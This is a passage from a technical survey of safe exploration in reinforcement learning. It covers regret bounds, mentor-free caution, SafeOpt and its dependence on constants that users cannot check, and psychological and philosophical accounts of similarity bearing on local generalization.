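Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, obtained sublinear regret in continuous state spaces without a mentor or resets. They assume that the same action has similar rewards and similar effects in nearby states. Their algorithm divides the state space into cells and pools everything it observes within a cell. It then follows the best policy for the most favourable MDP that fits its observations. With $m$ cells along each of $n$ dimensions, the regret is at most about

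$$H\left(m^n\sqrt{T} + \frac{LT}{m}\right),$$

leaving out logarithms and constants. The first term is the cost of learning about every cell, and the second is the cost of treating different states in a cell as the same. The best choice of $m$ gives regret of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms, the same exponent that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues obtain.

The number $H$ limits how much the starting state can affect the total reward, however long the run. Ortner and Ryabko assume that the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state, so the agent can make up for any error. A robot that goes down the stairs and can't climb back up loses reward at every later step, so no finite $H$ exists. Optimism would also be dangerous near the stairs, since the most favourable MDP might include a good delivery route down them.

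In other ways, Ortner and Ryabko assume less. Their similarity assumption holds for the robot even without the painted line. Moving its starting point by 1 centimetre shifts the 10-centimetre stretch where it may end up by 1 centimetre, which changes the distribution by a total variation distance of only 0.1. The assumption also doesn't depend on where a mentor would switch actions. With an optimal mentor, smooth payoffs implied local generalization. Smooth transitions don't, because the earlier proof relied on the mentor's action having the highest payoff, and distributions over next states have no such ranking.

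Ortner and Ryabko can also use a doubling trick when the horizon is unknown. The trick doesn't preserve sublinear regret when there are traps, because an extra 1% chance of getting trapped in the first phase can reduce all later expected reward by 1%.

Maillard and colleagues allow traps, but in MDPs with finitely many states, where the agent can learn about each state separately and needs no notion of similarity. Their agent can request rollouts, which show what would happen if it followed a policy of its choice. In a large class of multichain MDPs, they obtain "active regret" of order $\sqrt{T}$ with only about $\log T$ requested transitions. That is far less help than a mentor gives in the model of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell. However, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell point out that the regret bound of Maillard and colleagues also depends on how bad a single action can be, and that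 in the worst case it grows in proportion to $T$. They know of only one other regret guarantee for reward that relies on outside help, the one for Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning.

### Conditions that are hard to meet

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell list several limitations, including that the agent must know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on 1% of steps, the agent may make 10,000 wrong proposals in a million steps. In one dimension with a threshold of 0.001 and $L = 1$, the bound on catastrophe regret is then at least 10 and grows with the horizon.

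The agent must also observe the full state. If the mentor can see a wet floor that the robot's sensors miss, the mentor may act differently in two situations that look identical to the robot, and a distance check can't tell those situations apart.

Even with full observation, the agent has to compute distances between states exactly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike those the agent has learned from), which nobody knows how to build. The agent also still has to store a weight for every policy.

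They add that a mentor may be unavailable or slow to reply. They suggest that an agent might instead learn from bad but non-catastrophic experiences, as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning.

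## Learning caution from outcomes, without a mentor

An agent can also learn from its own experience, without asking anybody. If acting went badly in one situation, it will probably go badly in a very similar one. Liaw and Plaut, in *Learning When Not to Learn*, think this matters because it may be impractical to give every deployed AI system a human supervisor. Even where help will come eventually, the agent may have to behave safely until it does. However, the agent has no outcomes to learn from until it has tried something.

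### Acting or abstaining

Suppose a delivery drone trained at 20 °C and now has to work in all weathers. At each step it measures the temperature and either flies, using the policy it learned in training, or stays on the ground. The input is the difference from the training conditions, so 0 means 20 °C and −5 means 15 °C. (In general, inputs can have any number of dimensions $n$.) Staying on the ground always earns a reward of 0. Flying earns at most 1, but there is no limit on how much it can lose. After a flight the drone observes the reward with random noise added. If it stays on the ground, it learns nothing about what a flight would have earned.

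Liaw and Plaut make two assumptions about $r(x)$, the reward for acting on input $x$. Acting is beneficial under the training conditions, so $r(0) > 0$, and the reward is Lipschitz continuous, so it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It follows that

$$r(x) \ge r(0) - L\|x\| > -L\|x\|.$$

The possible loss is therefore bounded at any given distance from the origin, though no single bound holds at every distance. An agent that knows $L$ can tell before it acts how bad the outcome could be.

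Regret here is how far the agent falls short of one that always picks the better of the two options, and the aim is to make expected regret sublinear. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the agent doesn't know.

### Why the agent has to look at distance first

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can lead to infinite expected regret. If the reward for acting on input $x$ is $1 - L\|x\|$, an agent that always acts at the first step has an expected regret of at least $L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\| - 1$, which is infinite for some input distributions.

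The Cauchy distribution is an example. Half of its values lie within 1 of the origin, about 6% lie beyond 10 and about 0.6% lie beyond 100. Inputs between 10 and 100 add about $1.5L$ to the expected loss, and each further tenfold range adds the same again, so the expected loss is infinite even though the loss on any actual first step is finite. Waiting doesn't help, since the result also covers agents that abstain for a fixed number of steps before their first blind try. The result depends on extreme inputs being fairly common. If inputs are normally distributed, the expected loss from a first blind try is finite.

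Caution can also fail. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, and there are two possible worlds. In the good one, acting always earns 1. In the bad one, it earns $1 - L\|x\| = 1 - LT$. Both worlds satisfy the assumptions, and the agent can't tell them apart until it acts. Acting even once loses $LT - 1$ in the bad world, while never acting misses out on a total of $T$ over $T$ steps in the good one. With $L = 1$ and a million steps, each plan loses about a million in one of the two worlds, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret.

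This is much like Heaven or Hell, except that the agent also has a safe option, which still isn't enough. But the construction moves the inputs further away as the horizon grows, so it doesn't rule out success with a fixed distribution.

### A trusted region that grows with the horizon

The algorithm that Liaw and Plaut propose works as follows:

1. The agent draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and abstains on nearly every input outside it.
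2. It divides the ball into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$. (Bins that straddle the edge count as inside.) For each bin it keeps the average of the rewards it has observed there.
3. When an input lands in a bin, the agent acts unless it already has good evidence that acting there is harmful. After $k$ tries with an average reward of $\hat\mu$, it stops if

$$\hat\mu + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0.$$

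The term $\gamma(k)$ allows for bad luck and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The last term is the most that the reward can vary within one bin. Once the inequality holds, the agent never acts in that bin again.

For a million steps in one dimension, the radius is 13.8 and the bins are 0.01 wide, which gives about 2,760 bins. The drone flies only between about 6 °C and 34 °C, and it pools its experience of temperatures in the same 0.01 °C bin.

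Inside this region the agent isn't cautious at all. It acts until harm is shown, as an optimistic algorithm would, so its caution comes from distance alone. Suppose the reward for acting is $1 - |x|$, the noise is normally distributed with variance 1, and the averages the agent observes match the true ones. With the standard constant in $\gamma(k)$, it stops after roughly these numbers of tries:

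| Distance from the origin | Average reward for acting | Tries before the agent stops | Total loss in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 470 | 230 |
| 2 | −1 | 115 | 115 |
| 5 | −4 | 8 | 32 |
| 13 | −12 | 1 | 12 |

The agent learns quickly from severe harm and slowly from mild harm, but it learns about each bin separately. After a terrible flight at 33.00 °C, the drone may still try again at 33.02 °C, even though Lipschitz continuity guarantees that the result will be almost as bad. Liaw and Plaut note that their algorithm ignores this information.

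The radius is also a little arbitrary. It is the logarithm of a number of steps, so it is 13.8 in any unit of distance. If the drone measured temperature in Fahrenheit, its trusted region would extend 13.8 °F from the training temperature, or less than 8 °C. The radius doesn't depend on $L$ either, so if $L$ is 1,000, a single try near the edge can lose almost 13,800. None of this affects what happens as the horizon goes to infinity, but it matters a great deal for any particular run.

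### What the guarantee is worth

Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most

$$O\!\left((L+v)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,p(\ln T)\right),$$

where $v$ measures the variance of the noise and $p(\ln T)$ is the probability that an input lands at least $\ln T$ from the origin. The first term covers what the agent loses while it learns inside the trusted region, and the bin width involves the same trade-off as the size of Ortner and Ryabko's cells. The second term covers the good opportunities it may miss outside. For any fixed distribution, $p(\ln T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the regret is sublinear.

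With the constants and $L + v$ set to 1, the first term for a million steps in one dimension is about 1.9 million. An agent that never acted would have a regret of at most one million over the same period. The bound becomes useful only after about 25 million steps. In ten dimensions the exponent rises to 11/12, and the bound takes far longer to become useful.

The second term is negligible for normally distributed inputs, but with the Cauchy distribution about 4.6% of inputs lie beyond 13.8, and the agent abstains on them. If acting would always have earned 1, the agent gives up about 46,000 units of reward in a million steps. With a trillion steps, it still abstains on 2.3% of inputs. A designer who knew how common extreme inputs were could choose a better radius.

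Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations in one dimension, with up to 500,000 steps. They drew inputs from a normal or a Cauchy distribution and set the reward for acting to 1 everywhere or to $1 - |x|$. They compared their cautious algorithm with always acting, always abstaining and a standard algorithm for Lipschitz rewards that explores without regard to distance. The standard algorithm did well in three of the four cases, including the one where acting was harmful far from the origin but normally distributed inputs rarely landed there. It failed badly only when inputs far from the origin were common and acting on them was harmful. The cautious algorithm did well in all four cases. They offer these results as illustrations, and the results show fairly clearly when caution helps. However, the simulated rewards fit the assumptions perfectly, so the simulations can't show whether real tasks fit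 them too.

A more basic limitation, which Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, is that no error in their model is catastrophic at every horizon. A loss of one million ruins a run of a million steps, because it lowers the average reward by 1, but over a billion steps it lowers the average by only 0.001. A fatal crash is just as serious however many flights the operator has planned. They suggest that trap states might be a better model. They also guarantee only sublinear regret, which is weaker than the subconstant regret that an agent with a mentor can achieve.

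### Growing a set of safe choices

In another line of work, the agent tries something only after it has evidence that it is safe. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced for problems such as choosing a therapy. The agent picks each setting itself, rather than being given inputs, and observes a noisy score. Its goal is to find the setting with the highest score without ever testing one whose true score is below a safety threshold $h$.

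SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is already known to be safe. From there it certifies neighbours. If $\ell(x)$ is a lower estimate of the score at $x$, and scores change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then another setting $x'$ is safe whenever

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two settings.

For example, suppose a therapist can set the strength of a nerve stimulator to any whole number, the patient's comfort score must not fall below 0, $L$ is 1, and the scores are measured without noise. If setting 5 has a score of 3, every setting from 2 to 8 must be safe. The therapist tests setting 8 and finds a score of 2, so every setting up to 10 must also be safe. If setting 10 then scores 0.5, the expansion stops, because setting 11 might score −0.5. Setting 17 might be the best, but if 11 and 12 are painful, SafeOpt will never find it. Sui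 and colleagues accept this and compare their algorithm only with the best setting that it could have reached safely.

SafeOpt handles noise with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting, including untested ones. It tests the setting with the largest margin of error among the certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for a $\delta$ chosen by the user, every test in the whole run is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting nearly as good as the best reachable one.

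SafeOpt was tested on recorded film ratings and on recordings of how the muscles of rats with spinal cord injuries responded to electrical stimulation. It very rarely chose options below the safety threshold, while a standard optimizer did so fairly quickly. In the spinal cord experiment, though, the model's smoothness had been fitted to data from 351 stimulations, which a therapist with a new kind of patient would not have.

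Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to agents that have to travel from one state to another. A rover can't jump to a distant state just because it is safe, and a safe state may offer no safe way out. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, therefore enters a state only if it meets three conditions:

- The evidence from states already explored shows that it is safe.
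- The rover can get there through safe states.
- The rover can get back again through safe states.

The third condition deals with traps, which Liaw and Plaut's model leaves out. The agent must know in advance where each action leads, so only the safety of the states is uncertain.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on maps of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could be damaged if it tried to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees, and there was a crater it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without an unsafe move. The rover soon got stuck when the algorithm ignored the need to return, and when the algorithm ignored the slopes, the rover went over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

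But the successful run didn't use the settings from the safety theorem, because those would have made the rover very cautious. Turchetta and colleagues instead used a fixed, narrower margin of error, meant to keep the rover safe in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They also didn't use $L$ to decide which states were safe, and they had to tune the model to get both safety and good exploration.

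### A smoothness constant that users cannot check

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the user supplying the right constants. In the nerve stimulator example, the algorithm used $L = 1$ to certify that setting 7 would score at least 1. If scores can actually change by 3 per setting, setting 7 might score −3. But if the user cautiously chooses $L = 4$, the algorithm can't certify even setting 6 and never gets started.

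Agents that ask a mentor are less exposed to this because their algorithm doesn't use $L$, whereas SafeOpt uses its constants at every step to decide what is safe.

SafeOpt needs a second constant, a bound on the function's "RKHS norm", which measures how strongly the function can fluctuate, given the kind of smoothness that the Gaussian process assumes. A larger bound widens the margins of error. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that users have no way to obtain this bound. Mathematicians understand the norm well, but nobody knows how to derive a bound on it from what an engineer knows about a machine. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every existing implementation instead used a rule of thumb for the margin of error, such as two standard deviations, which invalidates the guarantee.

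They measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function:

| Margin of error based on | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (two standard deviations) | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| Norm of 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| Norm of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
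| Norm of 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee was supposed to keep unsafe runs to 1% for every function. With a norm of 2.5, the average rate across functions was just within that limit, but the rate for the worst function was more than 13 times as high. A norm twice the correct value was safe but left the algorithm unable to explore in two thirds of runs. The experiment shows that the guarantee is sensitive to the norm, which users would have to guess. The functions were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder.

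To fix this, Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, which drops the norm and certifies neighbours using only $L$ and a limit on the noise. If both are correct, every test is certain to be safe. In the same experiment, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and only 0.018% of its runs never got started. However, the experimenters gave it a value of $L$ calculated from the true function, plus 10%. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can at least interpret $L$, which measures how sensitive a machine is to its settings, and may know a limit for it. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions one application, to the steering control of cars, but says that finding an upper limit for $L$ in practice "is not trivial".

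Data can give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$. If settings one unit apart score 3 and 2.5, then $L$ is at least 0.5, but the function may still dip sharply between them. More tests would narrow the gaps between tested settings, but as Fiedler and colleagues point out, those tests already have to be safe.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, try to avoid this problem for the norm. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the observations so far and uses one of the largest of their norms as its bound. The bound was too low for only two of 200 test functions. They also tuned the controller of a real pendulum for 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. But the proof assumes that the true function's norm behaves like one more draw from the same random source, which they acknowledge amounts to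 a prior belief about the unknown function. The 200 test functions also came from a very similar source. Even if the assumption holds, the settings they used guarantee only about an 89% chance that a whole run is safe, which is low when harm is irreparable.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, take a more rigorous approach. They fit smooth curves through more and more points of the function. The norm of the fitted curve rises towards the true norm, and recent theory predicts how fast the gap should close, so they can extrapolate to the true norm. This requires noise-free measurements at points that are already safe to test. Engineers can get these when they want a fast approximation of a controller they can already compute, but a robot exploring unknown terrain can't. Wenzel and colleagues write that "no general solution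 exists so far".

Other recent work mostly keeps the assumption. Both *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) take the norm, or a bound on it, as known. The second paper argues that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the structure of the environment. That seems right, and *Heaven or Hell* makes the same point, but it doesn't show that the norm, or a bound on it, is a good thing to assume.

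Another reason to distrust constants based on safe experience is that Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be least smooth where they become unsafe. Suppose a controller multiplies a machine's deviation from balance by some factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9999 the machine slowly settles, but with 1.0001 the deviation grows exponentially, so a tiny change in the factor makes an enormous difference to the outcome. An agent that has tried only stable settings may have seen the outcome change only gradually from one setting to another, and it can infer very little from this about how sharply the outcome will change at the next setting.

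## What makes two situations similar

How sharply outcomes change between one situation and the next depends partly on how we measure the distance between them. The guarantees for agents with a mentor simply assume a distance that suits the task. The case for that assumption comes down to three claims:

- People and animals transfer what they learn between similar situations.
- Some way of encoding situations as points satisfies local generalization.
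- Under ordinary measures, such as millimetres or degrees, the world mostly changes gradually.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell state the claims about transfer and encoding explicitly, and the X-ray example from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues relies on gradual change. Gradual change matters most, and whether it holds varies widely between tasks.

### The experiments behind the claim about transfer

Both papers support the claim about transfer with the same two sources, one from psychology and one from education.

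The psychological source, *Action–effect knowledge transfers to similar effect stimuli* (Esser, Haider and colleagues, 2023), reports two reaction-time experiments. People pressed whichever of four keys matched a highlighted box on a screen, and each key produced its own picture, such as a banana or a pig. In the test, a picture appeared before each box. Seeing a banana first made people faster at pressing the banana key, and seeing a pineapple made them slightly faster too. In the second experiment, the similar pictures showed things that people handle in similar ways, such as a pushcart and a wheelchair.

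Ahrens, Liesefeld and colleagues (2026), in *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, repeated the first experiment with more than twice as many people. The speed-up for the original pictures was there again, but the one for similar pictures nearly vanished:

| Average speed-up on the matching key | Original pictures | Similar pictures | Unrelated pictures |
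|---|---|---|---|
| Esser and colleagues, first experiment (24 people) | 23 ms | 10 ms | 2 ms |
| Esser and colleagues, second experiment (29 people) | 30 ms | 14 ms | 4 ms |
| Ahrens and colleagues, direct replication (57 people) | 13 ms | 2 ms | −6 ms |

The 2 milliseconds are indistinguishable from zero, though the data are too ambiguous to rule out a small effect. Esser and colleagues had acknowledged that people might link the picture to the box and not to their own action. Ahrens and colleagues removed this possible confusion by also running two versions in which people chose freely which key to press during training. In these versions, even the original pictures produced no speed-up.

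Even if the original result were reliable, it would have little to do with safety. The highlighted box always showed people which key to press, so they never had to decide whether an old lesson applied. Pressing the wrong key also had no harmful consequences.

The educational source, Hajian's (2019) review *Transfer of Learning and Teaching*, warns in its abstract that the transfer teachers expect "does not always occur" and discusses how teaching can encourage it. Neither source shows that transferred knowledge is reliable.

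### Shepard's law of generalization

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalization, under which the tendency to treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls exponentially with the distance between them. Shepard and Kannappan (1990) describe the reasoning behind it in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. An animal that learns that a stimulus has some consequence assumes the stimulus belongs to a "consequential region", but doesn't know the region's location or size.

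Suppose a bird gets sick after eating a berry. It assumes that harmful berries fill some range of sizes that includes this one. If the range has length $s$ and could equally well lie anywhere that covers the first berry, it also covers a berry that differs in size by $d$ with probability $1 - d/s$, or zero if $d$ is larger than $s$. The bird doesn't know $s$, so it averages over the possible lengths, weighted by their probability density $p(s)$:

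$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty p(s)\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right)ds.$$

With $p(s) = \mu^2 s\,e^{-\mu s}$, which makes very short and very long ranges unlikely, the integral is exactly $e^{-\mu d}$. If harmful ranges are 4 mm long on average, $\mu$ is 0.5 per mm. The bird should then be 95% confident that a berry is also harmful if it is 0.1 mm larger, 61% if it is 1 mm larger and 22% if it is 3 mm larger.

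The law fits a wide range of data. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees follow it when they search at the wrong distance or in the wrong direction from a landmark. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends it to three sets of natural images, using judgments from 2,406 people. Learned fear spreads in a similar way. When Lissek and colleagues (2008) paired a ring of one size with electric shocks, people also startled at rings of other sizes, but they startled less as the difference in size grew.

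Shepard's argument supports the claim that lessons usually carry over between nearby situations when nothing steers the agent towards an edge of the harmful range. Local generalization is a stronger assumption. The bird's probability that a lesson fails to carry over is $1 - e^{-\mu d}$, which is never more than $\mu d$, so $\mu$ seems to play the part of the similarity constant $L$. But that probability is an average over all the places where the edge might be, and the actual edge is in one place. Local generalization has to hold even for two berries on either side of that edge, which can be almost the same size.

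In most of this research, the distances come from multidimensional scaling, which arranges stimuli as points so that the distances between them fit how similarly people or animals treat them. If generalization follows an orderly curve over these distances, it is systematic but not necessarily correct.

Shepard and Kannappan's theory predicts that an individual's generalization approaches the true probabilities as the individual finds more stimuli with the same consequence. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out that Shepard's original version covered only generalization from one known stimulus to one new one. A bird can sample several berries if they only make it sick, but when the consequence is a catastrophe, the additional examples have to come from someone else.

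### Failing to transfer and transferring wrongly

People don't reliably transfer what they learn to new situations, but it would be too strong to call human transfer generally weak. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) reviews a century of research and finds substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, while other important conditions remain untested. It distinguishes nine dimensions along which the new situation can differ from the old one, and argues against using a single figure for how well people transfer. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, calls transfer "notoriously difficult" to achieve. Students who have learned about energy in chemistry struggle to use the idea in biology.

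If a cautious agent doesn't notice that an old lesson applies, it will ask its mentor again. This is mostly harmless, since it only uses one more query. The dangerous error is to apply an old lesson where it doesn't work.

People make this error too. The US National Academies, citing Luchins and Luchins, describe negative transfer, in which experience with one set of events makes people worse at related tasks. In Luchins's puzzles, people have to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling the largest jar and pouring off 21, then 3, then 3 again. After several puzzles with the same solution, they get jars of 28, 76 and 3 and have to measure out 25. The old method gives 42. They only need to fill the 28-unit jar and pour off 3, but many people who have practised the old method miss this, while people new to the puzzle find it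 easy.

Transfer seems to depend on how similar the learner thinks two things are. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes two experiments in which people sorted animals into groups and learned about metamorphosis. The closer someone had placed an animal to the ladybug, the more likely they were to conclude that ladybugs go through metamorphosis too. But novices sorted partly by surface features, putting snakes with worms, and shrimp with other aquatic animals instead of other arthropods. A learner who sorts like this will transfer some lessons to the wrong animals, even if they are good at transferring.

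### Judged similarity is not a distance

Human judgment might still provide a suitable distance, if people could rate how similar two situations are. But a distance must be the same in both directions, and going directly from one point to another can never be longer than going through a third. Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that people's similarity judgments break the first rule and probably the second.

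In his best-known example, nearly everyone preferred the statement that North Korea is similar to China to the statement that China is similar to North Korea. Tversky explained such asymmetries by describing objects as sets of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of two objects $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A),$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is and the other Greek letters are weights. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one object has lower it.

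For example, a block letter E has four lines, and an F has three of them. Let $f$ count lines, with $\theta = \alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The similarity of F to E is then $3 - 0 - 0.5 = 2.5$, and the similarity of E to F is $3 - 1 - 0 = 2$. The values differ because $\alpha > \beta$, so a line found only in the first letter lowers the similarity more than a line found only in the second.

For detours, Tversky offered only an example, which he based on William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, turned this into a test. If similarity is $e^{-\text{distance}}$, as in Shepard's law, the rule about detours becomes

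$$\text{Sim}(a,c) \ge \text{Sim}(a,b) \times \text{Sim}(b,c).$$

If similarity falls exponentially with distance, and a razor and a knife have a similarity of 0.8, as do a knife and a fork, then a razor and a fork must have a similarity of at least 0.64. Yearsley and colleagues asked 431 people to rate pairs of countries or everyday things and found ratings that violated this rule. The result depends on treating a rating scale from 1 to 9 as a true measure of similarity. It also depends on the exponential curve, since a bell-shaped one would give a lower minimum.

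These findings affect only part of the theory. The bound on the cost of a mistake uses only the local generalization inequality and the check against the familiarity threshold $\varepsilon$, so it would still hold if the "distance" were asymmetric or violated the triangle inequality, as long as the local generalization inequality held. The bound on the number of queries would be lost, because it relies on the fact that only a limited number of points can fit into a space if they are all more than $\varepsilon$ apart. An agent that used human similarity ratings could therefore be just as safe, but the proof would not guarantee that it ever stopped asking.

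A deeper problem in the Jamaica example is that Cuba resembles its two neighbours in the chain in different respects, and anyone defining a distance must decide in advance how much each respect counts.

### An encoding that contains the answer

Plaut, Zhu and Russell respond to worries about the choice of distance. Their algorithm doesn't use the encoding itself, only the distances from the current input to certain earlier ones, so they write that it is enough for *some* suitable encoding to exist, and that the agent needn't know which one it is.

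But a suitable encoding always exists. Suppose the mentor can either brake or drive on, and we encode each input as 0 if the mentor would brake and 1 if the mentor would drive on. Two inputs with different codes are 1 apart, and borrowing the wrong action can't lose more than 1, so the inequality holds with $L = 1$. Two inputs with the same code are at distance 0, and borrowing advice between them loses nothing because the mentor would do the same in both. This works for any task and any mentor, including mentors for whom no $L$ worked when the input was the distance from a cliff.

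Like the line painted across the robot's corridor, this encoding puts a gap wherever the mentor switches actions, so an agent with a threshold below 1 would never make a mistake. But calculating the distance from a new input to an old one requires knowing what the mentor would do in the new one, and an agent that knew this wouldn't need a mentor.

Other encodings are easy to calculate but useless in different ways. One could encode a black-and-white image of a million pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, as a single enormous whole number. One could also give every possible image its own coordinate, which is 1 for that image and 0 for all others. With separate coordinates, any two different images are equally far apart. Tversky mentions a distance of this kind, 0 for identical objects and 1 for all others, to show how little the rules for distances require by themselves.

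To compare encodings fairly, we can multiply $L$ by the largest distance $D$ between any two inputs, since the product doesn't depend on the unit of distance. These values are enough for any mentor with two actions:

| Encoding | $L \times D$ | Dimensions | Can the agent calculate distances before asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor's action | 1 | 1 | No |
| The whole image as one number | a number with 2.4 million digits | 1 | Yes |
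| One coordinate for each possible image | 1 | a number with 2.4 million digits | Yes |

Any two of the three desirable properties are therefore trivial to achieve. The only difficulty is achieving all three together, and the existence of a suitable encoding does not show whether that is possible.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is "far from trivial", but argue that it is easier than constructing a full encoding. The argument has some merit, because overestimating the distance between two situations only makes the agent ask more often, and a dangerous action can get through only if the distance is underestimated. A crude measure could therefore be good enough if it always erred on the side of unfamiliarity. However, a small distance has to guarantee that the borrowed action is nearly safe in the new situation, so somebody still has to know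 which differences can be ignored.

### Similar in which respects?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar means little until we say in what respect, because any two things are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. For example, which two suitcases at an airport are most alike depends on whether we care about their colour, weight or destination. He also thought that once we have named the respect, the word "similar" adds hardly anything.

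A related result, Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem", is that all pairs of distinguishable objects are equally similar if all properties count equally. For example, two swans and a duckling form eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and each group can be treated as a property that its members share. The two swans share two of these properties, because they belong together to the group of swans and the group of all three birds. The duckling also shares two properties with each swan, so by this count a swan is no more like the other swan than like the duckling. In general, any two of $N$ distinguishable objects share $2^{N-2}$ properties.

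"Being a swan" seems to be a real property in a way that "being either the duckling or the swan on the left" is not, but the learner needs prior knowledge about birds to make that distinction. Tversky likewise held that people faced with a particular task first extract a short list of relevant features from everything they know.

An encoding represents each relevant feature as a coordinate and its importance as the scale of that axis. A doctor comparing X-rays gives a lot of weight to the size and density of a spot and none to the patient's shoe size. Someone who didn't know medicine couldn't tell from the images alone which of these to ignore. Engineers can try to learn a distance from data instead, but the learned distance may be wrong in unfamiliar cases.

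For any distance an agent can actually calculate, local generalization is therefore a claim about which features matter for which harm.

### Where small changes matter

The remaining question is whether measures that people already use come close enough. For many physical quantities they do. Drug doses are a good example, because pharmacologists often describe the risk of a toxic reaction with an S-shaped curve,

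$$p(x) = \frac{x^h}{x^h + c^h},$$

where $x$ is the dose, $c$ is the dose at which half of patients react, and $h$ sets how steep the curve is. With $h = 4$, raising the dose by 10% adds at most about 9.5 percentage points to the risk. That is a lot for one patient, but there is no cliff, and a 1% change adds at most about one point.

The same prescription can also be represented as text. "1.0 mg" and "10 mg" look almost identical, but the second dose is ten times the first. An agent that measured the distance between prescriptions by their spelling would place a harmless dose very close to a fatal one.

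Some boundaries are sharp, and many of these are man-made. In England a driver may have up to 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. At 81 the driver commits an offence, although the risk of a crash has hardly changed. With the same inputs and distances, local generalization can hold with a modest $L$ if the catastrophe to avoid is a crash, but if it is a criminal conviction, advice from just below the limit doesn't transfer to just above it unless the mentor keeps a margin, as the cautious driver did at the cliff.

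Yes-or-no facts cause a different problem. A penicillin allergy, for example, can make a routine prescription deadly. An encoding can handle this by giving the allergy its own coordinate, so that patients with and without it are far apart. But if 30 such facts matter, they can combine in about a billion ways, and the agent may need precedents for every combination it meets.

Written instructions are probably the hardest case. "Close the valve before starting the pump" and "Close the valve after starting the pump" differ in one word out of seven, and following the wrong one could wreck the plant. If we measure distance by the number of words that differ, the assumption holds with $L = 1$, as it does for whole numbers. But $L$ would have to be much smaller to be useful, and this example rules that out. A paraphrase with exactly the same meaning may also share hardly any words with the original,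 so the agent would ask about it needlessly.

Images look more promising. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between differently labelled images in four standard collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel. Apart from a handful of faulty examples, the distance between even the closest pairs was more than twice the size of the largest disturbances that researchers normally use to test image classifiers. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate on these images and insensitive to small disturbances.

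This is weaker support for local generalization than it seems. Any finite set of inputs has some gap, which can only shrink as the set grows. Photographers also rarely take pictures of things halfway between a cat and a dog, whereas an agent at work may often meet borderline cases. The gap helps only if a new image is within that distance of an earlier one, and most new photographs are much further away, measured pixel by pixel. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten kinds of object, copying the label of the nearest known image gives the wrong answer more than half the time.

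### What has to be true of a particular task

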